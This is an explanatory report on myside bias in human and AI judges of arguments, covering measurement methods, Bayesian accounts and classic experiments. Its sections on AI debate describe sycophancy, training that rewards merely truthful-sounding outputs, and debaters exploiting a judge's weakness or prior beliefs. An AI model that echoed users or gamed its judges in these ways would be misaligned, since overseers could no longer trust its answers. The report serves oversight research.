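# Myside Bias in Human and AI Judges of Arguments

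## What myside bias is, and why AI judges are compared with people

Myside bias is the tendency to rate, seek or produce arguments in a way that favours one's own prior opinion. It is easiest to see when two people who disagree read the same text. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) gave American participants 75-word arguments on political topics. One defended legal abortion, roughly as follows: Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion across the United States until 2022, weighed a pregnant woman's right over her own body against the unborn child's right to life. The child has only a potential for life until it can survive outside the womb, and abortions had to take place before that point. Abortion can therefore respect both rights, and should be legal.

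Before reading any argument, participants rated the claim that abortion should be legal on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. Later they rated the quality of the argument on a six-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. If two readers from opposite ends of the belief scale read the same 75-word argument for legal abortion, the one who thinks abortion should be legal will tend to rate it higher, even though the question is about the argument and not abortion. For an argument against legal abortion, the other reader will tend to give the higher rating.

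In this report, a judge is any person or program that scores an argument or names the winner of a debate. A judge's prior belief is the opinion it held on the issue before reading the argument. An argument is congenial if it supports the conclusion the judge already favours and uncongenial if it opposes that conclusion, so the same paragraph about Roe v. Wade can be congenial to one reader and uncongenial to another. The agreement gap is how much higher a judge rates congenial arguments than uncongenial ones of equal quality.

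### Neighbouring terms

Psychologists have many names for this family of effects. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2023) list several in *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd*, including "biased assimilation", "attitude congruence bias" and "defensive processing", and worry that the variety hides a common subject. Three related concepts still need to be distinguished from myside bias.

Confirmation bias is the wider habit of unknowingly gathering and using evidence to support whatever hypothesis one holds, even with no stake in it, as when guessing the rule behind a series of numbers. Belief bias is judging whether reasoning is valid by whether its conclusion is believable. The argument "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. People who reject it because whales cannot walk show belief bias.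 Partisan bias is myside bias in favour of a political party or camp. Somebody who likes a welfare policy better after hearing that their own party backs it shows partisan bias, even if they had no opinion on welfare before.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely. "Belief bias" first referred to formal arguments like the one about whales, where everybody agrees on what is believable. But Deans-Browne and colleagues call their abortion task a test of "everyday belief bias", and AI safety researchers have used "belief bias" for the general influence of prior beliefs on the evaluation of arguments. Both are myside bias as this report uses the term.

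### A good argument and a true conclusion

Whether an argument is good and whether its conclusion is true are separate questions, and prior belief plays a different role in each. Someone with years of solid evidence for a view should change their mind only a little after hearing one decent argument against it, because they are weighing that argument against the evidence they already have. They can still recognize that the argument is decent. In the sense that matters for judging, myside bias is the failure to recognize a decent argument when it opposes one's own view.

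Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, base their definition of partisan bias on this distinction. They count only differences in how people evaluate "otherwise identical information", and they exclude studies that only asked participants for their general attitude afterwards. Their reasoning comes from the theory of rational choice, which holds that a judgement should not change when only irrelevant features of the case change. A researcher can therefore test for bias without knowing how good an argument really is, by checking whether the mark depends on which side the reader is on.

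Prior belief can sometimes be relevant to judging quality. If a study's result contradicts a hundred others, it is reasonable to suspect a hidden flaw in the study. Ditto and colleagues concede that explanations of this kind are notoriously hard to rule out, and Baccini and colleagues construct a model in which a perfectly rational reasoner shows myside bias under certain conditions. An agreement gap therefore does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. It is still a problem in grading, because a student's grade then depends on who marks the essay. One precaution is a blinded rating, which the judge gives before knowing which side the argument or study supports, or who wrote it. A reader can assess a study's method before seeing its results. An argument about abortion is harder to blind because it usually reveals its conclusion early, but an editor can at least remove the author's name.

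### Language models as judges

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers train it further to make an assistant that responds to a prompt, which is the text a user supplies. An AI judge is a language model prompted to score arguments or name the winner of a debate. To score an argument, the model receives a prompt containing instructions, the argument and a scale, such as the abortion argument and its six steps from extremely bad to extremely good. The number in the model's reply is the verdict. For a debate, the prompt contains the transcript and a question about which side won or how probable each answer now is. Researchers can compare AI judges with people because they can give human participants the same instructions and scale. The prompt can also include a persona, which is a description of a person's beliefs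 or demographics that the model has to adopt.

A language model can have a stance on a disputed question, in the limited sense that most of its answers may fall on the same side when someone asks the question in twenty different wordings. Why a model would favour a side is less obvious than with a person, because it has no vote and no stake in, say, abortion law. Researchers can measure the stance without settling whether anything like belief lies behind it.

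A model can pick up opinions at several stages of training. The text it first learns from contains more of some opinions than of others. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, pulls the model towards whatever views those examples express. The next stage is preference training, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes how people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their scores, and the imitated scores serve as the reward for training the first. This process reinforces whatever the raters reward, deliberately or not. Raters with myside bias would give higher scores to answers they agreed with, and a model trained on those scores could end up expressing their opinions.

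Michael and colleagues are more concerned that training will reward models for merely sounding truthful if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. They also point to sycophancy, the tendency of trained models to echo the opinions a user seems to hold. An AI judge may therefore favour a side because of its training or because of a hint in the prompt, and a test has to distinguish these two causes.

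### Debate and consultancy

Researchers in AI safety became interested in the psychology of judges through the practical problem of how to supervise a system whose knowledge exceeds its supervisor's. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two such systems debate each other. Both receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and each system is trained to win.

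In their example, one agent proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed all these considerations alone but can follow each as it comes up. The scheme relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth convincingly.

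Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. They replace the judge with a fast procedure H that takes a statement and returns true or false. On its own, H can settle only problems in P, which a computer can solve quickly. If an agent may offer an answer x for H to check, H can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent may then reply with y, the question becomes whether some x holds up against every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another quantifier (∃ or ∀). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play can settle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. But the proof allows H to be chosen to suit the problem, and a human overseer has to use the judges available.

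Their one experiment already used a machine as the judge, an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. In the debates, two programs took turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and one for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate. Its errors with random pixels were scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could never point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Even so, the result is a small example of how debaters exploit a judge's weakness.

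Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. In Michael and colleagues' version, the judge faces a hard question with two possible answers, about a short story that only the experts have read. In debate, two experts defend one answer each. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and gets twice the space so that the judge reads the same amount per round. After each round the judge states a probability for each answer and either stops or continues. The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and ended at 70% on one answer scores about −0.61 if that answer is right and −1.84 if it is wrong. Over many sessions, judges score best by reporting their real degree of belief.

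In consultancy, one person assesses one adviser who may or may not be honest. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of ordinary preference training. They also assigned each debater a side in debate, as most later experiments do, whereas Irving and colleagues had let both agents argue for the same answer. In every version the judge decides the outcome, so training on these outcomes would teach the systems to produce what the judge accepts.

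### The worry about the judge

Irving and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves, under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" Suppose one agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The other may have a sound rebuttal whose premises both agents accept but the judge does not. Because a single debate follows only one line of argument, that agent may not get to try another rebuttal. Strong debaters would also learn to influence the judge's prior beliefs, which helps if such beliefs are easier to weaken than to strengthen, and hurts otherwise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda also published in 2018, left open whether people could judge accurately when the debaters were better than they were at persuasion and deception.

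Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, call for research on this worry. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias could end up with unbiased verdicts, while a judge who accepts whatever supports an existing opinion would reward debaters for reinforcing it. They suspect that debate works only if judges are above some threshold of ability, but they admit that this is only intuition and say that nobody knows whether people are above it. They propose running debates with people in all three roles, without waiting for the technology, to find out how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, and whether training helps. They want some of these debates to target known biases. For example, people could debate whether to interview a job applicant, with only the name on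 the CV varied. Nobody knows for certain who deserves the interview, but most would agree that the name should not decide it. Ditto and colleagues apply the same reasoning to political arguments.

For some years, the experiments that followed were poorly suited to studying myside bias, because a judge with no prior belief cannot show it. Michael and colleagues chose fictional stories so that judges would have only the debate to go on, and in 91% of their debates the judge began within five percentage points of even odds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. They then put claims about the disease to these people and to language models with and without personas.

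### The judge an AI system replaces

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They noted that one could check the model by showing the same debate to it and to a person. Outside debate research, language models are already replacing human judges. Schools and testing companies use them to score essays, online platforms use them to decide whether posts break the rules, and AI developers use them to rate the answers on which other models train, work that paid human raters used to do.

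The people who did these jobs were never perfect judges. If a school stops using a language model to grade essays, a teacher will grade them instead, and teachers also have views on topics such as abortion. Finding an agreement gap in an AI judge is therefore little help in choosing between the two until someone has measured the teacher's gap on similar essays. The human standard also varies by job, since a trained examiner with a marking guide judges differently from a volunteer moderator working late at night.

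Which judge counts as more biased also depends on the measure. Suppose half the readers on a panel support legal abortion and half oppose it, and each gives a 5 to essays they agree with and a 3 to equally good essays they disagree with. Every reader has an agreement gap of two points, but essays on both sides average 4. The panel therefore has no net lean, meaning that its average verdict does not favour one side beyond what the quality of the arguments warrants. Now suppose a model gives every essay on one side 4.5 and every equally good essay on the other side 4. Its gap is only half a point, but if it marks the whole country's essays, every student on the side it marks lower loses that half point, and no reader with the opposite opinion offsets the loss. Accuracy is another measure, available only where the right answer is known. A judge with no opinions could still do badly on it by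 believing whichever debater spoke more smoothly.

Debate is the one use where being less biased than a human judge may not be enough. If Irving and Askell are right about a threshold, an AI judge could improve on the people it replaced, still fall below the threshold, and keep rewarding whichever debater had learned to exploit its bias.

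## How to measure the same bias in a person and in a model

Suppose a language model scores two essays on taxation on a seven-point scale, giving the left-wing one 4.8 and the right-wing one 3.9. The 0.9 difference could mean that the model favours the left, that the left-wing essay is better, or both. With human raters, researchers can separate these explanations by recruiting people from both sides. A model usually has only one stance on an issue, so researchers need another way to find out what difference a fair judge would have given.

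### Cancelling out quality

Now suppose that people read the same two essays. Left-wing raters give the left-wing essay 5.0 and the right-wing one 3.4 on average, while right-wing raters give them 3.6 and 4.4. (All of these scores are invented.) The left-wing raters prefer the left-wing essay by 1.6 points, and the right-wing raters prefer it by −0.8 points, meaning that they like the other one better. The agreement gap is half the distance between these two preferences:

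gap = ½ [(5.0 − 3.4) − (3.6 − 4.4)] = ½ [1.6 − (−0.8)] = 1.2

Any real difference in quality raises or lowers both preferences by the same amount, because both groups read the same text, so the subtraction removes it. Adding the two preferences removes the bias instead, and leaves the difference in quality:

quality difference = ½ [1.6 + (−0.8)] = 0.4

By this calculation, the left-wing essay is 0.4 points better, and each group favours its own side's essay by 1.2 points more than it should.

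The second calculation, unlike the first, assumes that both sides are equally biased. The same four scores, with the same average gap of 1.2, could come from two equally good essays if left-wing raters had a gap of 1.6 and right-wing raters a gap of 0.8. Psychologists disagree about whether the two sides are equally biased. Ditto (2019) contrasts a symmetry hypothesis, that liberals and conservatives show similar levels of partisan bias, with an asymmetry hypothesis, that conservatives show more, and acknowledges that his own laboratory had published results consistent with each. When Ditto and colleagues pooled the American experiments, they found almost equal bias in the two groups, with correlations of .235 for liberals and .255 for conservatives. Equal bias is therefore a reasonable default, although it could still be wrong for a particular pair of essays.

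### Finding the zero point for a model

A balanced panel of human raters is the most direct benchmark for a model. In the example, the panel puts the fair difference at 0.4 and the model's difference is 0.9, so the model leans 0.5 points to the left. This estimate is correct only if the panel's left-wing and right-wing raters are equally biased. If the essays were really equally good and the left-wing raters were more biased, the model's lean would be 0.9. If the right-wing raters were more biased by the same margin, it would be only 0.1.

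Asking other AI judges is cheaper than recruiting people, but the AI judges may all be biased in the same direction. *PoliticsBench* (2026), a test of the political values that language models express in role-play, used three AI judges chosen to span the political range of the models tried. The judges agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-wing, they gave an average of 50.1 to a clearly left-wing control text and −62.3 to a clearly right-wing one. They gave 15.5 to a text written to be balanced, with very little disagreement. Either the text leaned left or the judges did, and we can't tell which from the scores. If the judges did, averaging their scores would not remove the bias, because they all shared it.

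Mirror-image material lets researchers measure bias without deciding what the ideal answer would be, because they only need to check whether the answers to the two versions match. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, a model answers two versions of a prompt in which two countries have traded places. An AI judge then compares the answers on five dimensions of bias, scores each dimension from 0 to 3, and names the country that any inconsistency favours. The judge counts it as unequal treatment if the model refuses only one version, but not if it refuses both. Because the judge might also favour a country, the researchers had it rescore some pairs with the countries' identities masked, which changed the scores only slightly. Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their scores agreed reasonably well with the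 judge's.

Arguments are harder to mirror than countries, since reversing the conclusion often makes an argument false or silly. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses assertions without evidence, such as the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, and reverses them by adding "not". Human raters gave both versions the lowest score for persuasiveness, but only one is true, so a model that scores it higher might be rewarding truth. This is less of a problem when the subject is invented and there is no truth to reward, so Zahraei and colleagues trained a model on documents about a person who does not exist.

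Implanting a belief in this way also lets researchers use the simpler method for people on models. They can train one copy of a model on praise for the invented person and another on criticism, which gives them two raters with opposite stances, and then calculate an agreement gap as before. The gap shows how strongly a belief can change the model's verdicts. It does not show which way the model leaned before the training, so it cannot replace a benchmark for a model already in use. Giving the model two opposed personas is quicker, but the gap may then reflect how well the model plays a role.

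### One person, a panel and a model

For a single judge with a fixed stance, the agreement gap and the lean are the same size. Each left-wing rater in the example leans 1.2 points to the left and each right-wing rater 1.2 to the right, while the model leans 0.5 to the left. On a panel, however, opposite leans cancel. If 60% of the raters are left-wing and 40% right-wing, the panel's net lean is

1.2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.24

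| Judge | Left-wing essay | Right-wing essay | Difference | Lean to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing rater | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Right-wing rater | 3.6 | 4.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 60/40 panel | 4.44 | 3.80 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Model | 4.8 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model is therefore less biased than any person on the panel, but about twice as biased as the panel as a whole. A more lopsided panel could be more biased than the model. With a share p of raters on the larger side, the panel's net lean is 1.2 × (2p − 1), which reaches the model's 0.5 when p is about 0.71. If five in six raters were left-wing, the panel would lean 0.8.

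This comparison assumes that many people read each essay. If one person drawn from the 60/40 pool marks each essay instead, the average error over thousands of essays is still 0.24 towards the left, but each essay gains or loses a good deal depending on the marker. A model would make the same half-point error each time. Which is worse probably depends on the use. A student might prefer the model's smaller error, while someone concerned with how a political position is treated overall might prefer the human errors, which partly cancel.

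Voting is different from averaging. Suppose five people drawn from the same pool vote on two equally good arguments, and each votes for their own side. The larger side has at least three of the five seats with probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

A side with 60% of the pool wins 68% of the votes. Adding voters raises that share, to about 98% with 101 voters, whereas the lean of an average score stays at 0.24 however many raters there are. A model with a small but perfectly consistent lean would name the same side every time two arguments were equally good, so even half a point on a seven-point scale can decide every close case.

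### Comparing results from different scales

Studies use scales of different lengths, so researchers usually report standardized measures. Cohen's d is a difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If ratings in the example had a standard deviation of 1.5, the agreement gap of 1.2 would be a d of 0.8. The correlation r expresses the same thing as the strength of the link between whether an argument is congenial and how high the rating is. When the two sets of ratings are equally large,

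r = d / √(d² + 4) and d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A d of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about .37. The pooled correlation of .245 that Ditto and colleagues reported for partisan bias corresponds to a d of about 0.51, or half a standard deviation.

Dividing a bias by the standard deviation of the ratings to get d can mislead when one of the raters is a model. People's ratings vary a lot, so their standard deviation is large. A model gives nearly the same score to the same argument each time if its temperature, the amount of randomness in its answers, is set to zero, as it was for the judge in *Poli-Bias*. Dividing by the tiny spread of those repeated scores turns a trivial bias into an enormous d. It is safer to compare people and models in points on a shared scale, or to divide both biases by the spread of the human ratings.

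### The Bayesian defence

These calculations treat any gap as a fault, and not everyone agrees that it is one. Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, argue that myside bias can be rational under certain conditions. They work within Bayesian theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' theorem to say how new information should change them. Let b be the probability that a person gives to a claim B before reading an argument A. The effect of the argument depends on its likelihood ratio x:

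x = P(A | ¬B) / P(A | B)

new probability of B = b / (b + x(1 − b))

The numerator of x is how probable A is if B is false, and the denominator how probable it is if B is true. If x is below 1 the argument supports B, and if x is above 1 it counts against B. A reader who is neutral about B uses x as it stands. Baccini and Hartmann propose that everyone else uses a distorted version:

x′ = 2x(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1

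If γ = ½ and an argument for B has x = 0.5, someone who is 80% confident in B perceives a ratio of 0.33 and treats the argument as stronger than it is. Someone who is 20% confident perceives 0.67 and treats it as weaker, while someone at 50% perceives 0.5. This fits three findings that Baccini and Hartmann take from earlier experiments: people overrate arguments that support their views and underrate those that oppose them, neutral people tend to show no bias, and people with firmer opinions show more of it.

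To justify the bias rather than only describe it, Baccini and Hartmann suggest that an argument also prompts the reader to ask whether B fits with everything else they believe. The answer is a further piece of evidence, E. If A and E are independent given whether B is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the reader should update on x times the ratio for E. Baccini and Hartmann then choose probabilities for E that make this product equal to x′. A reader who already believes B thinks it is more likely to fit their other beliefs if it is true than if it is false, so finding that it does fit gives them a reason to believe it more. An observer who sees only A will think the reader overrated A.

 

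The argument does not prove that real people reason well. Baccini and Hartmann chose the probabilities for E because these are plausible and give the right formula, and they leave a deeper derivation for later work. The argument may also count the same evidence twice, because fit with other beliefs presumably already helped to set b. Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge that it does, and reply that the new question is whether B fits in the light of A.

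The formula has some odd consequences too. With γ = ½, a person who is 80% confident in B would become more confident after reading any argument against B with a ratio between 1 and 1.5. The order of arguments also matters. Someone who starts at 50% and reads an argument with x = 0.5 and then one with x = 2 ends at about 55%, or at 46% if the order is reversed. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 50% either way.

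### Biased ratings and changed minds

If people strengthened their opinions whenever they read a weak counterargument, a mixed set of arguments should make opponents disagree more. *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation* (Bardolph and Coulson, 2017) tested this with 124 students at the University of California, San Diego. The students gave their opinions on six issues, including abortion, animal testing and school uniforms. They then rated six arguments of about 120 words on each of three issues. The arguments were all in favour on one issue, all against on another, and evenly mixed on the third. Finally, they gave their opinions on all six issues again.

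The students' ratings showed the usual bias: the more they supported a position, the higher they rated arguments for it and the lower they rated arguments against it, whether the arguments were mixed or all from one side. But their opinions still moved towards the arguments they read. Students who read only supporting arguments became more favourable on average, those who read only opposing arguments became less favourable, and those who read a mixture hardly changed. An argument that a student rated highly tended to move them in its direction, even if they had started on the other side. Opinions also drifted towards the centre on issues where students read nothing, so a drift towards the centre is not, by itself, evidence of persuasion.

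Bardolph and Coulson see this as support for a Bayesian account over one in which people defend their existing views. It shows that a biased rater can still learn, but it is weaker evidence that the ratings were fair, because a rater who takes a point off every opposing argument could still be moved a little by the good ones. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies politically motivated reasoning, warns that keeping an opinion after reading contrary evidence does not show motivated reasoning either. How much people change their minds is therefore a poor measure of bias.

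### Rating a study before seeing its results

*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) tested the defence more directly in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Celniker and Peter Ditto later published the experiments as *Of preferences and priors* (2024). Participants read about a scientific study and rated its methods. Half of them, chosen at random, gave a blinded rating before they learned the results, and the other half rated the methods afterwards. The results cannot have influenced the blinded ratings, so these show what people with a given opinion think of the methods alone.

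In the first experiment, participants judged a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states, one with the death penalty and one without. They answered eight questions on seven-point scales, such as whether ten pairs was an appropriate sample and whether the murder rate was a good measure of violent crime. Before answering, the unblinded group read that the murder rate was lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. A repetition with about twice as many people gave the clearest results. Among unblinded participants, ratings were 0.27 points higher for each extra point of prior support for the death penalty. Among blinded participants, the figure was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

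Nearly all of the bias came from people who disliked the result. Participants who doubted that the death penalty deters crime (one standard deviation below the average) rated the methods 5.22 when blinded and 4.11 when not. Those who believed in deterrence rated them 5.19 when blinded and 5.32 when not. An agreement gap cannot show whether people marked down the other side or marked up their own, but blinded ratings can, because they give each side its own baseline. They also remove the need to assume that both sides are equally biased.

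The effect was smaller in an experiment on trigger warnings, which are notices that a text may be distressing. In the last experiment, people rated the meta-analysis of partisan bias by Ditto and colleagues, but with invented results. Some participants read that liberals were about twice as biased as conservatives, and others read the reverse. Liberal-leaning participants rated the methods 0.81 points lower when they knew that the result was unflattering to liberals, and conservative-leaning participants rated them 0.59 points lower when they knew that it was unflattering to conservatives. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Liberal-leaning participants gave slightly higher ratings even when blinded to the result, perhaps because they trusted this kind of research more, but comparing people with similar feelings across the two conditions accounts for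 this.

A Bayesian can reply that a surprising result is a reason to suspect a flaw in the study. Celniker discusses a version of this reply by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost, and objects that people who judge quality by agreement can shut out evidence that would correct them. The reply works better for some of the eight questions than for others. A surprising result might make someone doubt whether the findings are valid, which was one of the questions, but it doesn't change the size of the sample, which was ten pairs of states. Celniker averaged the answers, which were correlated, so some of the effect could be legitimate suspicion.

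The experiments also separated what people wanted from what they expected. Supporting the death penalty is a preference, while thinking that it deters crime is a belief, and only the belief bears on whether a finding is surprising. In the larger death-penalty experiment, the preference and the belief each had their own effect on unblinded ratings, although most of their influence overlapped. A defence based on expectations does not explain the preference's separate effect. Celniker does not reject Bayesian theory over this, and writes that "people can be both Bayesian and biased", because the theory describes how people combine evidence with prior beliefs, not whether they assessed the evidence fairly.

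### Giving people a side at random

Preferences and knowledge are hard to separate in politics because people on opposite sides have spent years reading different things. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, one way to avoid this problem is to study new issues, on which people have almost no prior beliefs but may still have a group to defend. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, went further by randomly assigning identities in two experiments with 1,411 American adults, so that the groups did not differ in what they already knew.

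The method was a fake personality test that placed people in Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true or false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* gives as an example the statement that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Hubeny and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true statements from false ones (truth sensitivity) from how readily they accept any statement (the acceptance threshold). If H is the share of true statements that someone accepts, F the share of false ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

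sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For example, a member of Team Spain might accept 70% of true and 40% of false statements that flatter Spain, but 60% of true and 30% of false statements that flatter Greece. The sensitivity is about 0.78 for both teams, so this person is equally good at telling truth from falsehood in each case. The threshold is −0.14 for Spain and 0.14 for Greece, so this person needs less evidence to accept a flattering statement about their own team.

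Hubeny and colleagues found this pattern. People had lower thresholds for statements favorable to a team they had belonged to for a few minutes. Differences in knowledge cannot explain this, so a wish to protect one's group is enough to produce some bias. The experiments do not show how much of the gap between real Democrats and Republicans comes from this wish, and judging one-line facts is simpler than judging arguments.

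The lesson does not apply neatly to models, because their leanings can come from training text alone. The Bayesian defence is therefore more tempting for a model than for a person. If most of a model's training text supports a claim, the model may be right to give that claim a high probability.

### When the task is to score the reasoning

Whether this excuses a biased score depends on the judge's task. In Baccini and Hartmann's model, x is the strength of the argument and does not depend on the reader's prior belief. The distorted ratio x′ also includes extra evidence E, about how well the claim fits the reader's other beliefs. A reader deciding what to believe may have good reason to use E, but an examiner marking an essay does not, because E comes from the examiner's beliefs and not from the essay. If two examiners are 80% and 20% confident in the conclusion, they give the same argument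 ratios of 0.33 and 0.67 respectively, when both should give 0.5 under the marking guide.

A model that has learned from a thousand documents that an invented person is honest might reasonably believe it, but that belief does not make a one-sentence assertion of his honesty a good argument. Knowledge is relevant to marking when an essay relies on a false premise, and a marking guide can include a separate item for that. Vague wording causes more trouble. A question such as "How persuasive is this?" could be about the quality of the argument or about how far it persuaded the reader, and on the second reading an agreement gap may reflect honest answers. People and models have to receive the same wording, and it has to make clear whether they are rating the argument or its effect on them.

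When debate is used as an oversight method, the judge has to decide which answer is correct, so a well-founded prior belief should count. A judge who is 80% sure for good reasons but ignores this to appear neutral will be wrong more often. An agreement gap therefore doesn't prove that the judge made an error, and researchers need questions with known answers to find out whether the prior belief made the judge more or less accurate.

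## Laboratory experiments on people rating arguments

Psychologists have run experiments on the agreement gap since the 1970s, usually by asking people with opposite opinions to rate the quality of the same material.

### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known of these experiments is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both studies were fictitious, and each came in two versions with the same method but opposite results, so the same method produced evidence for deterrence for some students and evidence against it for others. The students also read criticisms of each study and replies to those criticisms, then rated how well each study was done and how convincing it was.

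In the experiment by Lord and colleagues, both groups of students preferred whichever study agreed with them. Ditto and colleagues later put the effect at a correlation of .643, which corresponds to a d of about 1.7. That is more than three times the average d they found for partisan bias. The effect was probably this large partly because Lord and colleagues picked only students with strong views. The estimate is also imprecise because the experiment had only 48 people.

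The experiment became famous for a different result. The students said the two studies had pushed their views further apart. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, find this unconvincing because Lord and colleagues asked students how their attitudes had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Other studies mostly support this doubt. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, but their evidence of polarization also came from people's own reports of change. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that people only occasionally moved from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence.

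Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with nearly 700 people and asked for their opinions before and after. Each report against deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale among conservatives, and by about 0.3 points among people who began with extreme views on either side. Taber and Lodge did find polarization with a more reliable measure of attitudes, mainly among students with strong views and good political knowledge. Overall, biased ratings are much easier to reproduce than polarization. Readers can give a low rating to a study they disagree with and still learn from it, as Bardolph and Coulson's students did.

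### What readers do with an uncongenial argument

Lord and colleagues suspected that people accept evidence that fits their beliefs at face value and scrutinize the rest. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) developed this idea into a step-by-step model. In this model, reading an argument automatically brings to mind some of what readers already believe about the issue. They search memory for material to use against the argument only if it conflicts with those beliefs, and whatever they find lowers their rating.

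A simpler explanation is that people on opposite sides remember different facts. If so, they should have about the same number of thoughts whichever argument they read. Edwards and Smith's model instead predicts that people will spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs and have more thoughts about them.

Edwards and Smith tested the model on 54 undergraduates at the University of Michigan, who had given their opinions in a survey four to six weeks earlier. Each student rated 14 arguments, one on each side of seven issues. Each argument gave one premise for a conclusion, for example that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. Edwards and Smith told the students to judge only how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and warned them that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion. The arguments on the two sides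 were well matched, with average ratings of 3.53 and 3.57 out of 7.

On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it, and took longer to read the opposing ones. The students then had three minutes per issue to write down whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. Those who disagreed with the conclusion usually wrote more, and most of what they wrote was against it. Some made the same objection twice in different words.

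Students with moderate opinions showed the same tendency, but less reliably. The two issues without a clear gap were death sentences for murderers under sixteen and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Edwards and Smith suggest that the students knew less about these issues and were less motivated to argue about them. If so, a judge's agreement gap on one topic may poorly predict the same judge's gap on another.

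Their other experiment examined the role of emotion. The participants were 85 Brown University undergraduates with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty. Each rated one short argument against the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty rated the argument far lower than opponents did. The published test statistic converts to a correlation of about .76, although the sample again had no undecided people. Supporters with strong feelings about the issue gave the lowest ratings, even though their opinions were no more extreme than those of the calmer supporters.

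Looking hard for flaws in an argument is reasonable and may turn up real ones, but readers are unfair if they examine arguments they dislike more closely than arguments they like. If people do this, the difference between their ratings of the two should come mostly from marking down the arguments they dislike. Celniker found this pattern in blinded ratings of death-penalty research.

Readers might also improve a congenial argument by adding supporting facts they already know. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a surprise memory test on 112 Americans. After rating eight arguments, participants saw ten statements about each and had to say which had been in the text. If they had been adding facts, they should have falsely remembered congenial statements that were not in the text. As usual,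 participants rated congenial arguments higher, but their beliefs did not have a consistent effect on memory.

Taber and Lodge thought Edwards and Smith's arguments were too tame to provoke much bias, so they took theirs from political organizations, including the National Rifle Association and an anti-handgun campaign, and edited them to similar length and difficulty. In two experiments, 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments on each side of either gun control or affirmative action from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told them to be objective and set their feelings aside. Students who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics still rated their own side's arguments higher.

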